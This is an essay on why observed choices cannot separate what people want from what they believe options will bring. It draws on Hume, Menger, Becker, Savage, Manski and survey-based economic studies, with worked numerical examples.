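# Wants, Beliefs About What Satisfies Them, and the Limits of Inferring Preferences from Choices

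## How wants and beliefs combine in a choice

People's choices depend partly on what they want and partly on what they believe each option will bring them. Friends, advertisers, political movements or AI systems may change what a person expects from an activity, and so change her choices, without changing her underlying wants. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have each developed a version of this distinction, though their terms differ more than their ideas do.

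Suppose Marta's employer offers her eight more paid hours a week, which she would otherwise spend with friends. She cares about both security and companionship. The extra hours would add to her savings, and she believes they would also protect her job, because she thinks that when her managers have to cut staff, they dismiss the people who go home early. Evenings with friends would bring companionship and a little security, since friends help out in a bad month. She takes the hours. Her reasoning depends on what she values and on how she thinks her workplace operates, and she may be mistaken about the workplace.

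Some definitions keep the parts apart. A *want* is something a person values for its own sake, such as health, company or standing. An *activity*, x, is anything she can choose to do, buy or support. An *outcome*, Z, is what an activity yields that she cares about. The *production function* is the actual relation between activities and outcomes, Z = f(x): what eight more hours at that firm would in fact do for Marta's savings, her job and her social life. The *perceived production function*, f-hat, is the relation she believes to hold. Her wants enter as a utility function U, a rule that gives higher numbers to outcomes she values more. Wants and beliefs together produce a *derived preference*, which is a ranking of activities:

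V(x) = U(f-hat(x))

From the activities open to her, Marta picks the one with the highest U(f-hat(x)). What she then lives with is U(f(x)). (If she is unsure what an activity will bring, f-hat(x) is a set of possible outcomes with probabilities attached, and she averages U over them.)

Suppose Marta values a unit of company twice as much as a unit of security, so that U = security + 2 × company. She expects the extra hours to bring 6 units of security and 1 of company, for a total of 8. She expects the evenings to bring 1 of security and 3 of company, for a total of 7, so she chooses the extra hours. But her managers cut staff by department, regardless of who leaves when, so the only security she gains is from her savings, which count as 2 units. With the 1 unit of company, her total is 4, when the evenings would have given her 7. With correct beliefs she would have ranked the evenings first,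 and that ranking, by U(f(x)), is her *informed preference*.

A false belief does not always make a person worse off. If Marta had expected 4 units of security from the hours, still twice the true amount, she would have valued them at 6 and gone to see her friends.

### Hume and Menger on means and ends

The philosophical version is much older than the notation. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that a desire or emotion, which he called a "passion", could count as unreasonable in only two ways. A person may fear or hope for something that does not exist, or may misjudge causes and effects and so choose means that are insufficient for the end. Even then, he added, the judgment is strictly speaking what is unreasonable, not the passion, because a passion such as anger or thirst does not represent anything and so cannot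 be true or false as a belief can.

Hume gives the example of desiring a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent. When somebody convinces him that he is mistaken, he stops wanting it. The same goes for actions he wills only as a way of getting something else. His willing of them is "only secondary", and he becomes indifferent to them once he learns that they do not have the effect. This is very nearly the definition of a derived preference. It is probably too simple as psychology, since habits and cravings can outlast the beliefs that started them. Hume also went further than the distinction requires, holding that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched breaks no rule of reason. A reader can reject that claim, and think some wants are open to rational criticism, while still agreeing that a mistake about fruit is a different kind of fault.

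In *Principles of Economics* (1871), Carl Menger listed four conditions that must all hold for a thing to be a good: there is a human need, the thing has properties that can cause that need to be satisfied, people know of this causal connection, and they have enough command over the thing to use it. The third condition makes belief a formal part of the definition. Under it, a plant that cures fever is not a good among people who don't know that it does.

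The connection may involve several steps. Bread satisfies hunger directly, flour only by way of bread, grain by way of flour, and a field by way of grain. Someone who buys a field in order to eat therefore relies on a chain of beliefs, and f-hat includes all of them. Marta likewise believed that her hours would improve her managers' opinion of her, that their opinion would protect her job, and that her job would give her security, but the second belief was wrong.

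People can also believe that a thing has an effect it does not have. Menger called such things "imaginary goods", and included charms, love potions, divining rods, most cosmetics and most of the medicines of early civilisations. In each case f-hat assigns the thing an effect that f does not. His second class of imaginary goods contains things that serve needs people only imagine they have, such as medicines for diseases that do not exist. Most of these reduce to the first kind, because the patient wants health and is mistaken about whether the medicine will improve it. Instruments of torture, which he also lists, are harder to explain this way, and there Menger seems to be condemning the want itself.

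Ludwig von Mises, a later economist of the Austrian school, thought the category pointless. In *Epistemological Problems of Economics* he observed that people bid and pay for cosmetics and idols as they do for anything else, and that economists have to explain those prices too. He would have replaced Menger's second and third conditions with a single one, that the people concerned believe the thing can satisfy their want. This seems right for explaining prices, since demand depends on f-hat whether or not f-hat is accurate. But Menger's distinction is still useful, because someone who buys a useless fever remedy stays ill, and a theory that includes only f-hat cannot describe that. Mises also held that economists infer a person's scale of values from her actions. This scale ranks activities and goods, so it is V, which already incorporates her beliefs.

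### The household as a producer

Traditional consumer theory assumed that households get utility directly from goods, such as meat and theatre tickets. In the 1960s, several economists developed a different approach, which *Leisure, Home Production and Work* credits to Gary Becker, Kelvin Lancaster and Richard Muth, among others. According to the paper, the central idea is that market goods are inputs into a process whose products yield utility.

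In Lancaster's version, as Wierenga (1984) describes it in *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model*, a product is a bundle of characteristics that satisfy the consumer's wants. On this view, people want a car only for its speed, room, reliability and perhaps the admiration it brings, and cars supply these in different proportions.

Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, added the consumer's time as an input. In his model, households combine market goods x and time T to make each "commodity" Z = f(x, T), and their utility depends on these commodities. Seeing a play, for example, takes actors, a script, a theatre and the playgoer's evening, while sleeping takes a bed, a house and a night. The full cost of either is the price of the goods plus the earnings the person gives up during that time.

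Hours of work are then the time left after a household decides how much to use in consumption. Suppose Marta's hourly wage rises while her other income falls by enough to cancel the gain. Her evenings with friends, which use a lot of time and few goods, become more expensive relative to things that use more goods and less time. Becker predicts that she will shift away from them and work more. The trade-off between labour and leisure is a special case, in which one commodity uses only time and all the others use only goods. His equations do not contain a second production function for what the household believes. Marta's hours can change because wages, prices or incomes change, but no term represents her beliefs about how managers choose whom to dismiss.

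Twelve years later Becker and George Stigler put the same apparatus to a more ambitious use. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". One does not argue over tastes, in their reading of the proverb, for the same reason that one does not argue over the Rocky Mountains, which are there, will be there next year, and are the same for everyone. The household maximises

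(1) U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ)

where it produces each commodity according to

(2) Zᵢ = fᵢ(X₁ᵢ, …, Xₖᵢ, t₁ᵢ, …, tₗᵢ, S₁, …, Sₗ, Yᵢ)

Here the X terms are quantities of market goods, the t terms are the time each member of the household puts in, the S terms are each member's human capital (skill, training and experience), and Y is everything else. If U is fixed and the same for everyone, differences in behaviour must come from (2) or from prices and incomes.

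Stigler and Becker's leading case is music. The more good music a person hears, the more she tends to want, which Alfred Marshall had treated as a change in her character or tastes. Stigler and Becker say instead that she enjoys music *appreciation*, which she produces from listening time and musical skill. Past listening builds that skill, so an hour at a concert yields more appreciation at forty than at twenty. This lowers the "shadow price" of appreciation, the value of the resources she uses to produce a unit of it, and she consumes more even though her tastes have not changed. Past heroin use, by contrast, lowers the capacity to produce euphoria and so raises its shadow price. A user whose demand for euphoria is insensitive to that price takes more and more heroin to obtain less and less euphoria.

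This may explain nothing and just move an unobservable from U into S. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by whether it is more useful than the alternative. They do derive some predictions from it. For example, time spent on music is more likely to rise with exposure the more elastic the demand for appreciation (that is, the more strongly it responds to cost), and the apparent addiction to music may be weaker in old age, when there are fewer years left in which to use the skill. Someone who says only that tastes changed has no reason to expect either. But a few derivations are far from enough to show that everyone has the same tastes. Separating wants from beliefs does not require that claim, because U can differ between people and change over a lifetime and still be distinct from f-hat.

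The treatment of heroin also shows how much depends on accurate beliefs. A user who correctly anticipates the later harm, they argue, is better off than he would be if somebody prevented him from using it. The conclusion follows only because f-hat and f coincide by assumption. For a user who has misjudged the harm it may well fail. (Stigler and Becker come closer to a separate f-hat when they turn to advertising, which they treat as a change in what consumers know or believe about a product.)

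Robert Pollak points out in *Allocating Time* (2011) that economists in Becker's tradition typically assumed that people have no "process preferences", meaning that they care whether they cook or clean only because of the meal or the tidy room that results. Plainly many people do care about the work itself, and Marta may like hers. We can keep the framework by counting the pleasantness of the hours as another outcome, which the definition of an outcome given above allows. But anyone who may add outcomes at will can fit the scheme to any behaviour. Pollak also notes that if one unit of each good produces one unit of a matching commodity, the household production model reduces mathematically to the traditional one. Without further assumptions about tastes or technology, it therefore places no new restrictions on what people will buy.

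### The expectancy-value model in psychology

Psychologists who study attitudes reached a similar structure from another direction. In the expectancy-value model, which is associated above all with Martin Fishbein, a person's attitude A towards an action is a sum over the consequences she has in mind:

A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

Each b is the strength of her belief that the action will have a given consequence, often expressed as a probability, and each e is how good or bad she considers that consequence. Suppose Marta thinks it 80 per cent likely that the extra hours will save her job, and rates keeping the job at +3. That consequence contributes 2.4 to her attitude. If a colleague persuades her that the chance is only 10 per cent, the contribution drops to 0.3, even though she still rates keeping the job at +3.

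The b terms correspond to f-hat and the e terms to U. Wierenga notes that the characteristics in Lancaster's economic theory link directly to the multi-attribute models of behavioural consumer research, which have this same form. The psychological version is narrower in one respect, because a plain sum can't represent diminishing returns (a fifth evening with friends counts as much as the first) or consequences that matter only in combination. V(x) = U(f-hat(x)) can represent both. To predict whether Marta will choose an action, one also has to compare her attitude towards it with her attitudes towards everything else she could do with the time.

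### A wrong belief or an unusual want

Suppose Marta has a colleague, Ines, who takes the same eight hours. Ines knows how the firm cuts staff. She grew up in a household always short of money, and a unit of security is worth three units of company to her, so her U is 3 × security + company.

| | Expected value of the hours | Expected value of the evenings | Actual value of the hours | Actual value of the evenings |
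|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Ines | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

(Each row uses that woman's own scale, so the numbers compare across a row and not between rows.)

Only Marta is making a mistake, though friends might call both women workaholics. If both learned how the firm really chooses whom to dismiss, Marta would go back to her evenings, while Ines would carry on because she already knew. To persuade Ines to work less, a friend would have to change what she cares about or show her that the savings will do less for her security than she thinks. A friend who treats Ines as misinformed will lecture her on facts she already knows. If the friend instead takes Marta's long hours as a preference for work and respects it, Marta will keep losing her evenings for nothing.

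The confusion is easy to make in ordinary speech because "prefer" and "want" can take any object. Marta can say she wants the hours, wants to keep her job and wants to feel safe, all in the same grammatical form, though only the last may be something she values for its own sake. She may not know which it is herself, particularly if she has worked long hours for years and no longer thinks about why. Economists who wrote utility functions directly over goods made the same distinction hard to see in their notation. This does no harm for many purposes. Someone who only needs to predict whether Marta will be at her desk on Thursday can use V without asking where it came from, as long as she learns nothing new before then.

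The habit extends to politics, where the activity is supporting something. Two neighbours may both want rents that ordinary people can afford. One supports a cap on rents because she expects it to keep them down, and the other opposes it because he expects landlords to stop letting flats. Each may well accuse the other of not caring about tenants. They disagree about f, but a researcher who asked them only whether they favoured the cap would record a difference in preferences.

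## Why choices alone do not separate wants from beliefs

Marta and Ines took the same extra hours, Marta because she misunderstood her workplace and Ines because of what she cared about. Nobody who saw only that decision could have known which woman was mistaken. In general, an observer still could not tell after watching them make many more decisions, however much the conditions varied.

Suppose Ann and Ben work at the same firm, and each can spend Thursday evening on overtime or with friends. Both want standing at work, where one unit of standing is the respect of one more colleague. Ann gives each unit a weight of 2 and believes the overtime will impress three colleagues, so she values it at 6. Ben cares far more about standing and gives each unit a weight of 6, but he expects to impress only one colleague, so he also values the overtime at 6. Both value an evening with friends at 5, so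 both work overtime.

Changing the terms would not help their employer tell Ann and Ben apart, because they accept and refuse the same offers every time. If the friends have a spare concert ticket that raises the value of the evening by 2 for each of them, both leave. If the firm offers twice as much overtime, Ann expects to gain the respect of six colleagues and Ben expects to gain the respect of two, and each values that respect at 12.

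The overtime actually impresses one colleague, as Ben believes, so Ann is mistaken. If someone tells them this and they believe it, Ann will value overtime at 2 and time with her friends at 5, so she will switch to seeing her friends. Ben will still value overtime at 6 and time with his friends at 5, so he will keep working overtime.

### The general argument

A person's choices depend on her wants and beliefs only through V(x) = U(f-hat(x)). Let T be any invertible transformation of outcomes, which means that a second transformation, T⁻¹, exactly reverses it. Define a new utility function and a new set of beliefs:

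U\*(z) = U(T⁻¹(z)) and f\*(x) = T(f-hat(x))

Someone with these wants and beliefs would value an activity at

U\*(f\*(x)) = U(T⁻¹(T(f-hat(x)))) = U(f-hat(x)) = V(x)

So the transformed person ranks every activity as the original person does. For example, Ben is Ann after a transformation that divides standing by three and leaves company unchanged. He expects a third as much standing from each activity as she does, but gives each unit of standing three times as much weight.

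Price changes do not help, because prices and income determine which activities a person can afford, and V determines which of those she picks. Two people with the same V therefore make the same purchases at every price. An observer with unlimited data could at best learn how a person ranks all the activities open to her, and would still not know how V divides into U and f-hat. (Researchers in machine learning have a corresponding result for systems that infer goals from behaviour.)

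The alternatives can be far from the truth. If T reverses the sign of standing, Ann dislikes attention and believes overtime will spare her three units of it, and she still values the overtime at 6. Most of us would dismiss this description, probably rightly, but we would be relying on what we know about people in general or on having talked to her, not on her choices. Her choices do rule out a few things. For example, if she strictly prefers overtime to an evening with friends, she can't believe that the two will bring exactly the same outcomes.

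To get further, an economist has to assume something about wants or about beliefs, and two different assumptions can fit the same choices perfectly. If he assumes that people know what overtime brings, he uses the true yield of 1 and infers that both Ann and Ben put a weight of 6 on standing, which is right about Ben but wrong about Ann. If he instead follows Stigler and Becker in assuming that everyone has the same tastes, and settles on a weight of 2, he infers that both expect to impress three colleagues, which is right about Ann but wrong about Ben.

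Changes in choices over time are just as ambiguous. If Ann stops working on Thursdays, she may have learned that only one colleague notices. Or she may still expect to impress three, but care only a third as much as before about the respect of each. Either way, the value she places on overtime falls from 6 to 2. Her choices could be the same whether an influencer persuaded her that overtime impresses hardly anyone or persuaded her to care less about her colleagues' opinions.

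Economists who work with household production face a related problem even when everyone's beliefs are correct. In *The Relevance of the Household Production Function and Its Implications for the Allocation of Time* (1975), Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter argued that the approach confuses tastes with technology. Becker's method explains behaviour by the shadow prices of commodities, which is an alternative to explaining it by tastes only if those prices do not themselves depend on tastes. Pollak and Wachter argued that shadow prices are independent of tastes only under special conditions, including that no activity produces two commodities at once.

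A dinner with friends might cost £20 and provide both a meal and an evening's company. Someone who values the meal at £15 is in effect paying £5 for the company, while someone who values the meal at £5 is paying £15 for it. The restaurant and the bill are the same for both, so an economist who explained their behaviour by the different "price" of company would be attributing to technology a difference that came from their tastes in food. Since most of what people do with their time yields more than one thing they care about, the objection seems to apply very widely.

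### Probabilities and the value of money

People are often unsure what an activity will bring. Economists usually assume that people in this position weight the utility of each possible result by how likely they think it is. If so, it may seem that we can measure a person's beliefs, and so separate them from her wants, by finding the odds at which she will bet.

A farmer is indifferent between two tickets, one that pays £100 if there is a drought next summer and one that pays £100 if there isn't. The more obvious explanation is that he considers a drought as likely as not and values the money equally either way. If £100 has a utility of 10 for him, each ticket is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Another explanation is that he thinks the chance of drought is only 25 per cent, but has much more use for money in a drought, when his income is low. If £100 has a utility of 20 in a drought and 6⅔ in a normal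 summer, the drought ticket is worth 0.25 × 20 = 5 and the other is worth 0.75 × 6⅔ = 5. His indifference shows only that probability times utility is the same for both tickets, and infinitely many combinations of probabilities and utilities meet that condition.

The statistician Leonard Savage had seemed to show otherwise. In 1954 he proved that if a person's ranking of uncertain options satisfies certain axioms, she ranks them as if by expected utility, with a unique probability for each state of the world. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, explains why this does not settle the matter. Let p be the probabilities from Savage's theorem and q any other probabilities that give every state some chance. If we multiply the utility of each outcome in state s by p(s)/q(s), then

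p(s) × u(z) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(z)

and the person ranks every option as before. The farmer's alternative beliefs come from this formula, with multipliers of 2 for a drought and ⅔ for a normal summer.

Savage did include two axioms to prevent this. One requires a person to rank prizes in the same order whatever state occurs. The other requires that the size of the prize not affect which event she chooses to bet on. A farmer who needs money more in a drought can satisfy both, since he always prefers £100 to £50, and he would be just as indifferent between the tickets if they paid £50. To obtain unique probabilities, Savage must also assume that a given outcome has the same utility in every state, and no set of choices between uncertain options can confirm that. Baccelli notes that one could even assign the same probabilities to everybody who satisfies the axioms and attribute all their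 differences to utility, which is the reverse of Stigler and Becker's strategy.

The answer also depends on what the observer assumes has constant value. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, point out that there may be several reasonable candidates, each of which can lead to a different "unique" probability. Suppose our farmer can sell a sack of grain for £30 in a drought and £10 otherwise, and that his utility in either kind of summer is proportional to the money he receives. Since he is indifferent between the two £100 tickets, he will also be indifferent between one sack if there is a drought and three sacks if there is not. An observer who assumes that a sack is worth the same to him in any weather will conclude that he puts the chance of drought at 75 per cent, while one who assumes this about a pound will conclude that he puts it at 50 per cent.

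A person's choices can look the same whether he thinks an event is impossible or doesn't care about having money if it happens. For example, a man who will pay nothing for a ticket that pays out only if he dies by Friday may be certain that he will live, or he may not value money that arrives after his death.

The economist Jacques Drèze was raising such objections by 1961, and Edi Karni has returned to them over several decades. According to Baccelli, Drèze may also have been the first to notice that people can often influence the events they bet on. A farmer, for example, has some control over whether his crop fails. If he holds a ticket that pays when it fails, he may take less trouble to save it. The probability of failure then depends on which ticket he holds, and his utility may too, because saving a crop is hard work. Baccelli shows that these two effects can cancel out, so that someone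 whose probabilities and utilities both vary with what he does can still behave exactly as Savage's theory predicts.

Karni looked for a way to recover the probabilities. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler gave axioms for people whose utility varies with events, but the axioms did not determine the probabilities, so they had to offer a separate economic reason for selecting one set. In *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (2016) suppose that the person also ranks lotteries that determine both the prize and the state. The farmer would have to compare, for example, a one-in-three chance of "drought and £100" with a one-in-two chance of "normal summer and £100". He may well have an opinion about that, but an observer would have to ask him, because nobody can produce a drought to offer him the choice. In *On the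 Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, Karni and Mongin (2000) add that even when a person's preferences appear not to depend on the state, a method that allows for such dependence may yield different probabilities from the standard one.

Baccelli observes that multiplying a person's utilities in a given state by a positive number does not change how she ranks outcomes in that state, or how averse she is to risk. So an observer can learn a good deal about her desires while learning almost nothing about her beliefs, but only if he already knows which outcome each option produces in each state. He knows this with lottery tickets, but with overtime he is also trying to find out what Ann thinks she is getting.

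### Manski on fair offers and college places

In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the econometrician Charles Manski observes that choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that economists have generally avoided this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. He also notes that "preferences" usually means preferences over outcomes (U) in applied work on expected utility, while decision theorists often use it to mean preferences over actions (V).

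One of Manski's illustrations is the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists had taken as evidence that people value fairness. Manski considers selfish proposers, who care only about their own payoff, and fair-minded ones, who want to maximise the product of the two payoffs. Either type may hold any of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. The best offers for a sum of $100 are as follows.

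| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% at $0 to 100% at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $50, slowly at first | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish. One of the selfish proposers thinks that only an offer of the full $100 is sure to be accepted. She believes an even split gives her a 50 per cent chance of $50, which is worth $25. Offering $40 would give her a 40 per cent chance of $60, and offering $60 a 60 per cent chance of $40, both worth $24. She offers half because she fears rejection. An experimenter could remove that fear by taking away the other player's right to refuse, and anyone who still shared the money would need another motive. The proposer would then know what each offer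 would bring, so the experimenter would no longer have to guess her beliefs.

Real decisions seldom allow this. Manski's other example is the decision to go to college, which economists assume depends on what young people expect to gain from it. He describes three earlier studies that made quite different assumptions about those expectations. Richard Freeman assumed that students expected the average income of an earlier group who had chosen the same subject. Robert Willis and Sherwin Rosen assumed that students knew how incomes depended on ability and other characteristics. Manski and David Wise assumed that students judged a college by their own test score and the average score of its students.

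A researcher's assumption about what people believe can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose able students gain much more from a degree than others do, but everyone expects the average gain. Their larger gain will then not make able students keener to enrol. A researcher who assumes that students know their own gains will see that enrolment doesn't vary with those gains, and may conclude that young people do not care about income. But they may care a great deal and be wrong about how much a degree would raise their own income.

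Manski finds it implausible that people have correct expectations. A teenager who wants to know how much a degree will raise her earnings faces the same problem as labour economists, who disagree about the answer after years of study. Savage's axioms do not solve this, since they require a person's beliefs to be consistent but not accurate. This is probably Manski's most damaging point, because economists relied on the assumption of correct expectations to infer preferences from choices.

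### Which situation leaves a person better off

Economists also use choices to judge whether people are better off, but Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that choices alone can never show which situations are better for people, even if people never make mistakes and the economist has unlimited data. Their argument, which does not concern false beliefs, begins from the possibility that a person's happiness depends on the options she had as well as the one she took. Someone on a diet, for example, may enjoy an apple less if there was also candy on the table.

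Her happiness when she picks x from the set of options X is h(x|X). If she is rational, she picks the x that makes h(x|X) highest. Adding the same constant to her happiness for every option in X doesn't change her choice from X, so we cannot infer the constant from anything she chooses. But the constant affects whether she is happier facing X or some other set. By making it large enough, we can make any situation the best one for her, whatever she does.

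Kőszegi and Rabin's most extreme case is a person who always chooses cake over a painful early death, but who would be happier if death were unavoidable. Letting her choose between having that choice and having death forced on her would not reveal this, because she could still avoid death, and under her strange preferences she would. As they say, common sense is enough to dismiss this example. Common sense helps less with a man who gives money whenever he has the chance, because he may enjoy giving, or he may give out of guilt and wish that nobody had asked.

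In experiments, most people would choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each, which might suggest that they don't mind coming out behind. But when other researchers asked people how they would feel about various settlements, they reported less satisfaction if the other party got more. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that both findings can be true, because people may dislike coming out behind but dislike even more the thought of costing someone $15 to prevent it. They do not think this undermines most of welfare economics, since it is often reasonable to assume that only the outcome matters. But they want economists to acknowledge that this is a psychological assumption, which they cannot test by observing choices.

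They are more hopeful about detecting mistakes, if the economist can find a setting where some of a person's preferences are obvious. Suppose a woman has just seen a coin land heads three times. She prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. After three tails she favours heads in the same way, and when she has seen no flips she takes whichever bet has the larger total payoff across the two outcomes. If money is worth the same to her however the coin lands, she must believe a run of heads makes tails more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy.

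Next, after three heads, she chooses a bet that gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over one that gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. This would baffle anyone who thought she understood coins, because she is giving up fruit for nothing. But she expects tails, so she thinks she is choosing four oranges over five apples, and we can infer that she prefers oranges. The inference depends on Savage's assumption that money has the same value in every state, which is safe for coin flips, though it was doubtful for droughts.

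### Whether economics needs more than V

Some economists accept that choices do not separate U from f-hat but deny that this matters. The best-known defence of this position is *The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005). The paper mainly opposes using brain scans and psychological findings to test economic models, but its argument also covers beliefs. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that a theory's "testable implications" are its content (quoted in Schipper, 2009, *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*). If a new theory based on other evidence predicts new choices, economists can test it with choices, and if it doesn't, it adds nothing. On this view, U and f-hat are just a way of writing V, and it makes no difference which pair is the real one, just as it makes no difference whether a rectangle of area 6 is 2 by 3 or 1 by 6 when only the area matters.

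For many purposes this is right. If the government taxes overtime pay, and the tax affects Ann and Ben alike, an economist who knows V can predict what both will do. Finding out that Ann is mistaken about her colleagues would not improve his prediction. The same is true for any change in prices, wages or rules that does not affect people's beliefs about the consequences.

But suppose the firm publishes a survey showing that overtime impresses only one colleague. Ann will leave and Ben will stay, which no one could have predicted from V, because it is the same for both. The difference between them therefore has content by Gul and Pesendorfer's own test, since it leads to different choices. They could reply that an announcement is a feature of the situation, like a price, and that economists can observe how people choose with and without it. This works for announcements that people have already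 heard. To predict how employees will respond to a new one, the firm has to find out what they currently believe, for instance by asking them.

Financial markets provide a larger example. Noah Smith, in the Noahpinion post *"The Case for Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), discusses the finding that stock returns are slightly predictable over long periods. Some economists attribute this to changes in investors' willingness to bear risk, and others to expectations that are not rational. In the standard formula, the price of an asset is the expected value of its payoff multiplied by a term for how much investors value money in each state. We therefore can't tell from prices which of the two has changed, just as we couldn't from the farmer's tickets. But Smith argues that if surveys of investors' expectations predicted prices, an economist who used them would forecast better than one who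 ignored them. He also concedes that neuroscience had so far contributed little to economics, and that Gul and Pesendorfer's practical warnings had held up well.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, object to the principle itself. They argue that even if choices were the only evidence, theories need not be only about choices. Archaeologists have little evidence except pots and other objects, but their theories are about how people lived. A science also has no reason to fix its evidence in advance, since better instruments can make more things observable. An economist could accept all this and still doubt that survey answers are reliable, which is a more serious objection to using them than the claim that they are irrelevant.

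The reply is weaker when the question is welfare. Schipper quotes Gul and Pesendorfer as defining welfare as "synonymous with choice behavior". In response, he imagines a box that picks x over y. We might say that whatever is inside is better off with x, until we learn that it is a sophisticated machine and not a human being. Since someone could build a machine to copy any finite list of human choices, economists who count only people's welfare must already rely on something other than choices.

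The definition also gives odd results for Ann. Suppose the firm abolishes overtime. She and Ben are both worse off judging by their choices, since each loses an activity worth 6 and is left with one worth 5. Judging by what they want and what overtime actually brings, Ben is worse off, but Ann is better off because she has moved from an activity worth 2 to one worth 5. If the firm had published its survey a week earlier, she would have given up overtime voluntarily, and the same definition would have implied that abolishing it did her no harm.

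## What further evidence can separate them

When someone's choices could reflect either unusual wants or mistaken beliefs, an economist can ask her what she expects. Ann would say that overtime impresses three colleagues, and Ben would say that it impresses one. The economist could then infer from their choices how much each cares about standing. Researchers can also offer people bets, give them new information or compare them with experts. Each of these methods relies on some assumption that choices cannot confirm, but it is usually weaker than assuming that everybody's beliefs are correct or that everybody wants the same things.

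### Asking people what they expect

Some economists use people's stated expectations in structural models. To build one, a researcher writes down the decision a person faces, including what she wants and what she thinks will happen, and leaves some of the numbers blank. He then looks for the numbers that bring the choices the model predicts closest to her actual ones. In *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, Koşar and O'Dea (2022) use a model of work and saving to explain what survey answers about expectations add.

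A fifty-year-old woman who saves a large part of her pay may be patient, or she may expect the government to cut her pension. A model of her saving includes both her patience and the pension she expects, and many combinations of the two may fit her savings. Interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey, ask people how much they expect to receive. With her answer, a researcher can put the expected pension into the model and use her savings to estimate her patience.

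To separate wants from beliefs, the survey question has to be about the consequences of a choice. The same survey also asks people how likely they are to be working full-time after 62, and Koşar and O'Dea explain how researchers can use those answers too. But when people predict their own choices, their answers depend on what they want as well as what they believe, so they are closer to reports of V than of f-hat.

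Stated expectations can reverse a conclusion about what someone wants. *Using Expectations Data to Infer Managerial Objectives and Choices* (Chan, Hamilton and Makler, 2008) studied the marketing manager of a large university arts centre, which put on 146 shows between 1997 and 1999. Some shows were popular and others avant-garde, such as one by a troupe of Vietnamese water puppets. The manager spent more on advertising the avant-garde shows, though far fewer people came to them. She may have wanted people to see such work, since presenting it was part of the centre's mission, or she may have overestimated how much the public would like it or how much the advertising would help.

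Before each season she forecast the ticket sales for every show, and the centre used her forecasts to choose halls and staff. About 36 per cent of tickets had sold before she advertised any show individually. A month before each performance, she looked at the early sales and decided how much to spend on advertising. Chan and colleagues compared her forecasts with actual sales to infer her beliefs about each kind of show and about advertising, and they modelled how the early sales would have changed those beliefs. They then calculated how much she must have valued selling an extra ticket for her spending to make sense given what she believed.

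Her beliefs about prices were roughly right, but she was too optimistic about the appeal of avant-garde shows and about advertising in general. This optimism did not explain all of her spending. Chan and colleagues estimate that an extra ticket to an avant-garde show was worth $16.60 more to her than the $30 or so that the centre received for it. When they assumed that all her beliefs about demand were correct, the estimate fell to minus $12.80, which would mean that the extra ticket was worth less to her than the money it brought in.

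The sign changes because advertising was about three times as effective for avant-garde shows as for the others, while the manager thought it was equally effective for all shows. Someone who knew the true figures and cared only about revenue would have spent even more on the avant-garde shows than she did. If we assume she knew them, the only explanation for her spending less is that she disliked avant-garde art. Chan and colleagues find such a dislike implausible given the centre's mission. The mission is fairly weak evidence, since a manager need not share her employer's tastes, and the case for the positive estimate rests mainly on her forecasts.

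She had good reason to make those forecasts accurate, since her superiors saw them and a mistake could leave a show in the wrong hall. The forecasts were closely correlated with actual sales (0.85). But she overestimated the audience for 59 per cent of avant-garde shows, compared with 26 per cent of all shows, and Chan and colleagues suggest that she may have expected large audiences because she wanted them. If she believed her forecasts, this does not bias the estimate, because her spending depended on her belief, whatever its source. If she privately expected fewer people and wrote down what she hoped for, the estimate attributes to optimism some spending that came from her wants, and an avant-garde ticket was probably worth more to her than the estimate implies.

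In *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, Manski (2017) asks how often survey answers mix beliefs with preferences. Teenagers in one American survey greatly overestimated their chance of dying within the next few years, perhaps because they could not separate how likely death was from how bad it would be. In a 1994 survey, men put their chance of being burgled in the coming year at 16 per cent on average and women at 17 per cent, though only 5 per cent of the men and 3 per cent of the women had been burgled in the previous year. But Manski and his co-author found no such pessimism about losing a job or health insurance, and older adults estimate their chances of living to 75 reasonably well. Manski thinks answers to probability questions generally measure beliefs, but leaves open whether dread explains the overestimates of death and burglary.

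The answers can still be less precise than they look. Manski and Francesca Molinari asked 552 people to estimate their chance of living to 75, then asked whether they had meant the number exactly. Just under half said they had. Of the rest, 248 had a range in mind, averaging 17.6 percentage points wide. A researcher who enters "30 per cent" into a model as an exact belief may therefore be assuming more precision than the respondent intended.

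Economists have recently begun to design survey questions around the model they want to estimate. In *Presidential Address*, Almås, Attanasio and Jervis (2024) argue that measurement and theory should develop together, and they use a pilot survey to estimate a model of parents' behaviour. A mother who spends little on her child's learning may care more about other things, or she may think the spending would make no difference. The survey, in the Kagera region of Tanzania, therefore asked separately about parents' tastes, their beliefs about what such investments would achieve, and bargaining power within the couple. The supplement to the address describes some practical difficulties. The researchers obtained usable answers from 423 households, and put the questions about tastes to mothers in some, fathers in others and couples jointly in the rest. But the parents in the fathers' group were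 about seven years older, so a difference between the groups might reflect age rather than disagreement between mothers and fathers.

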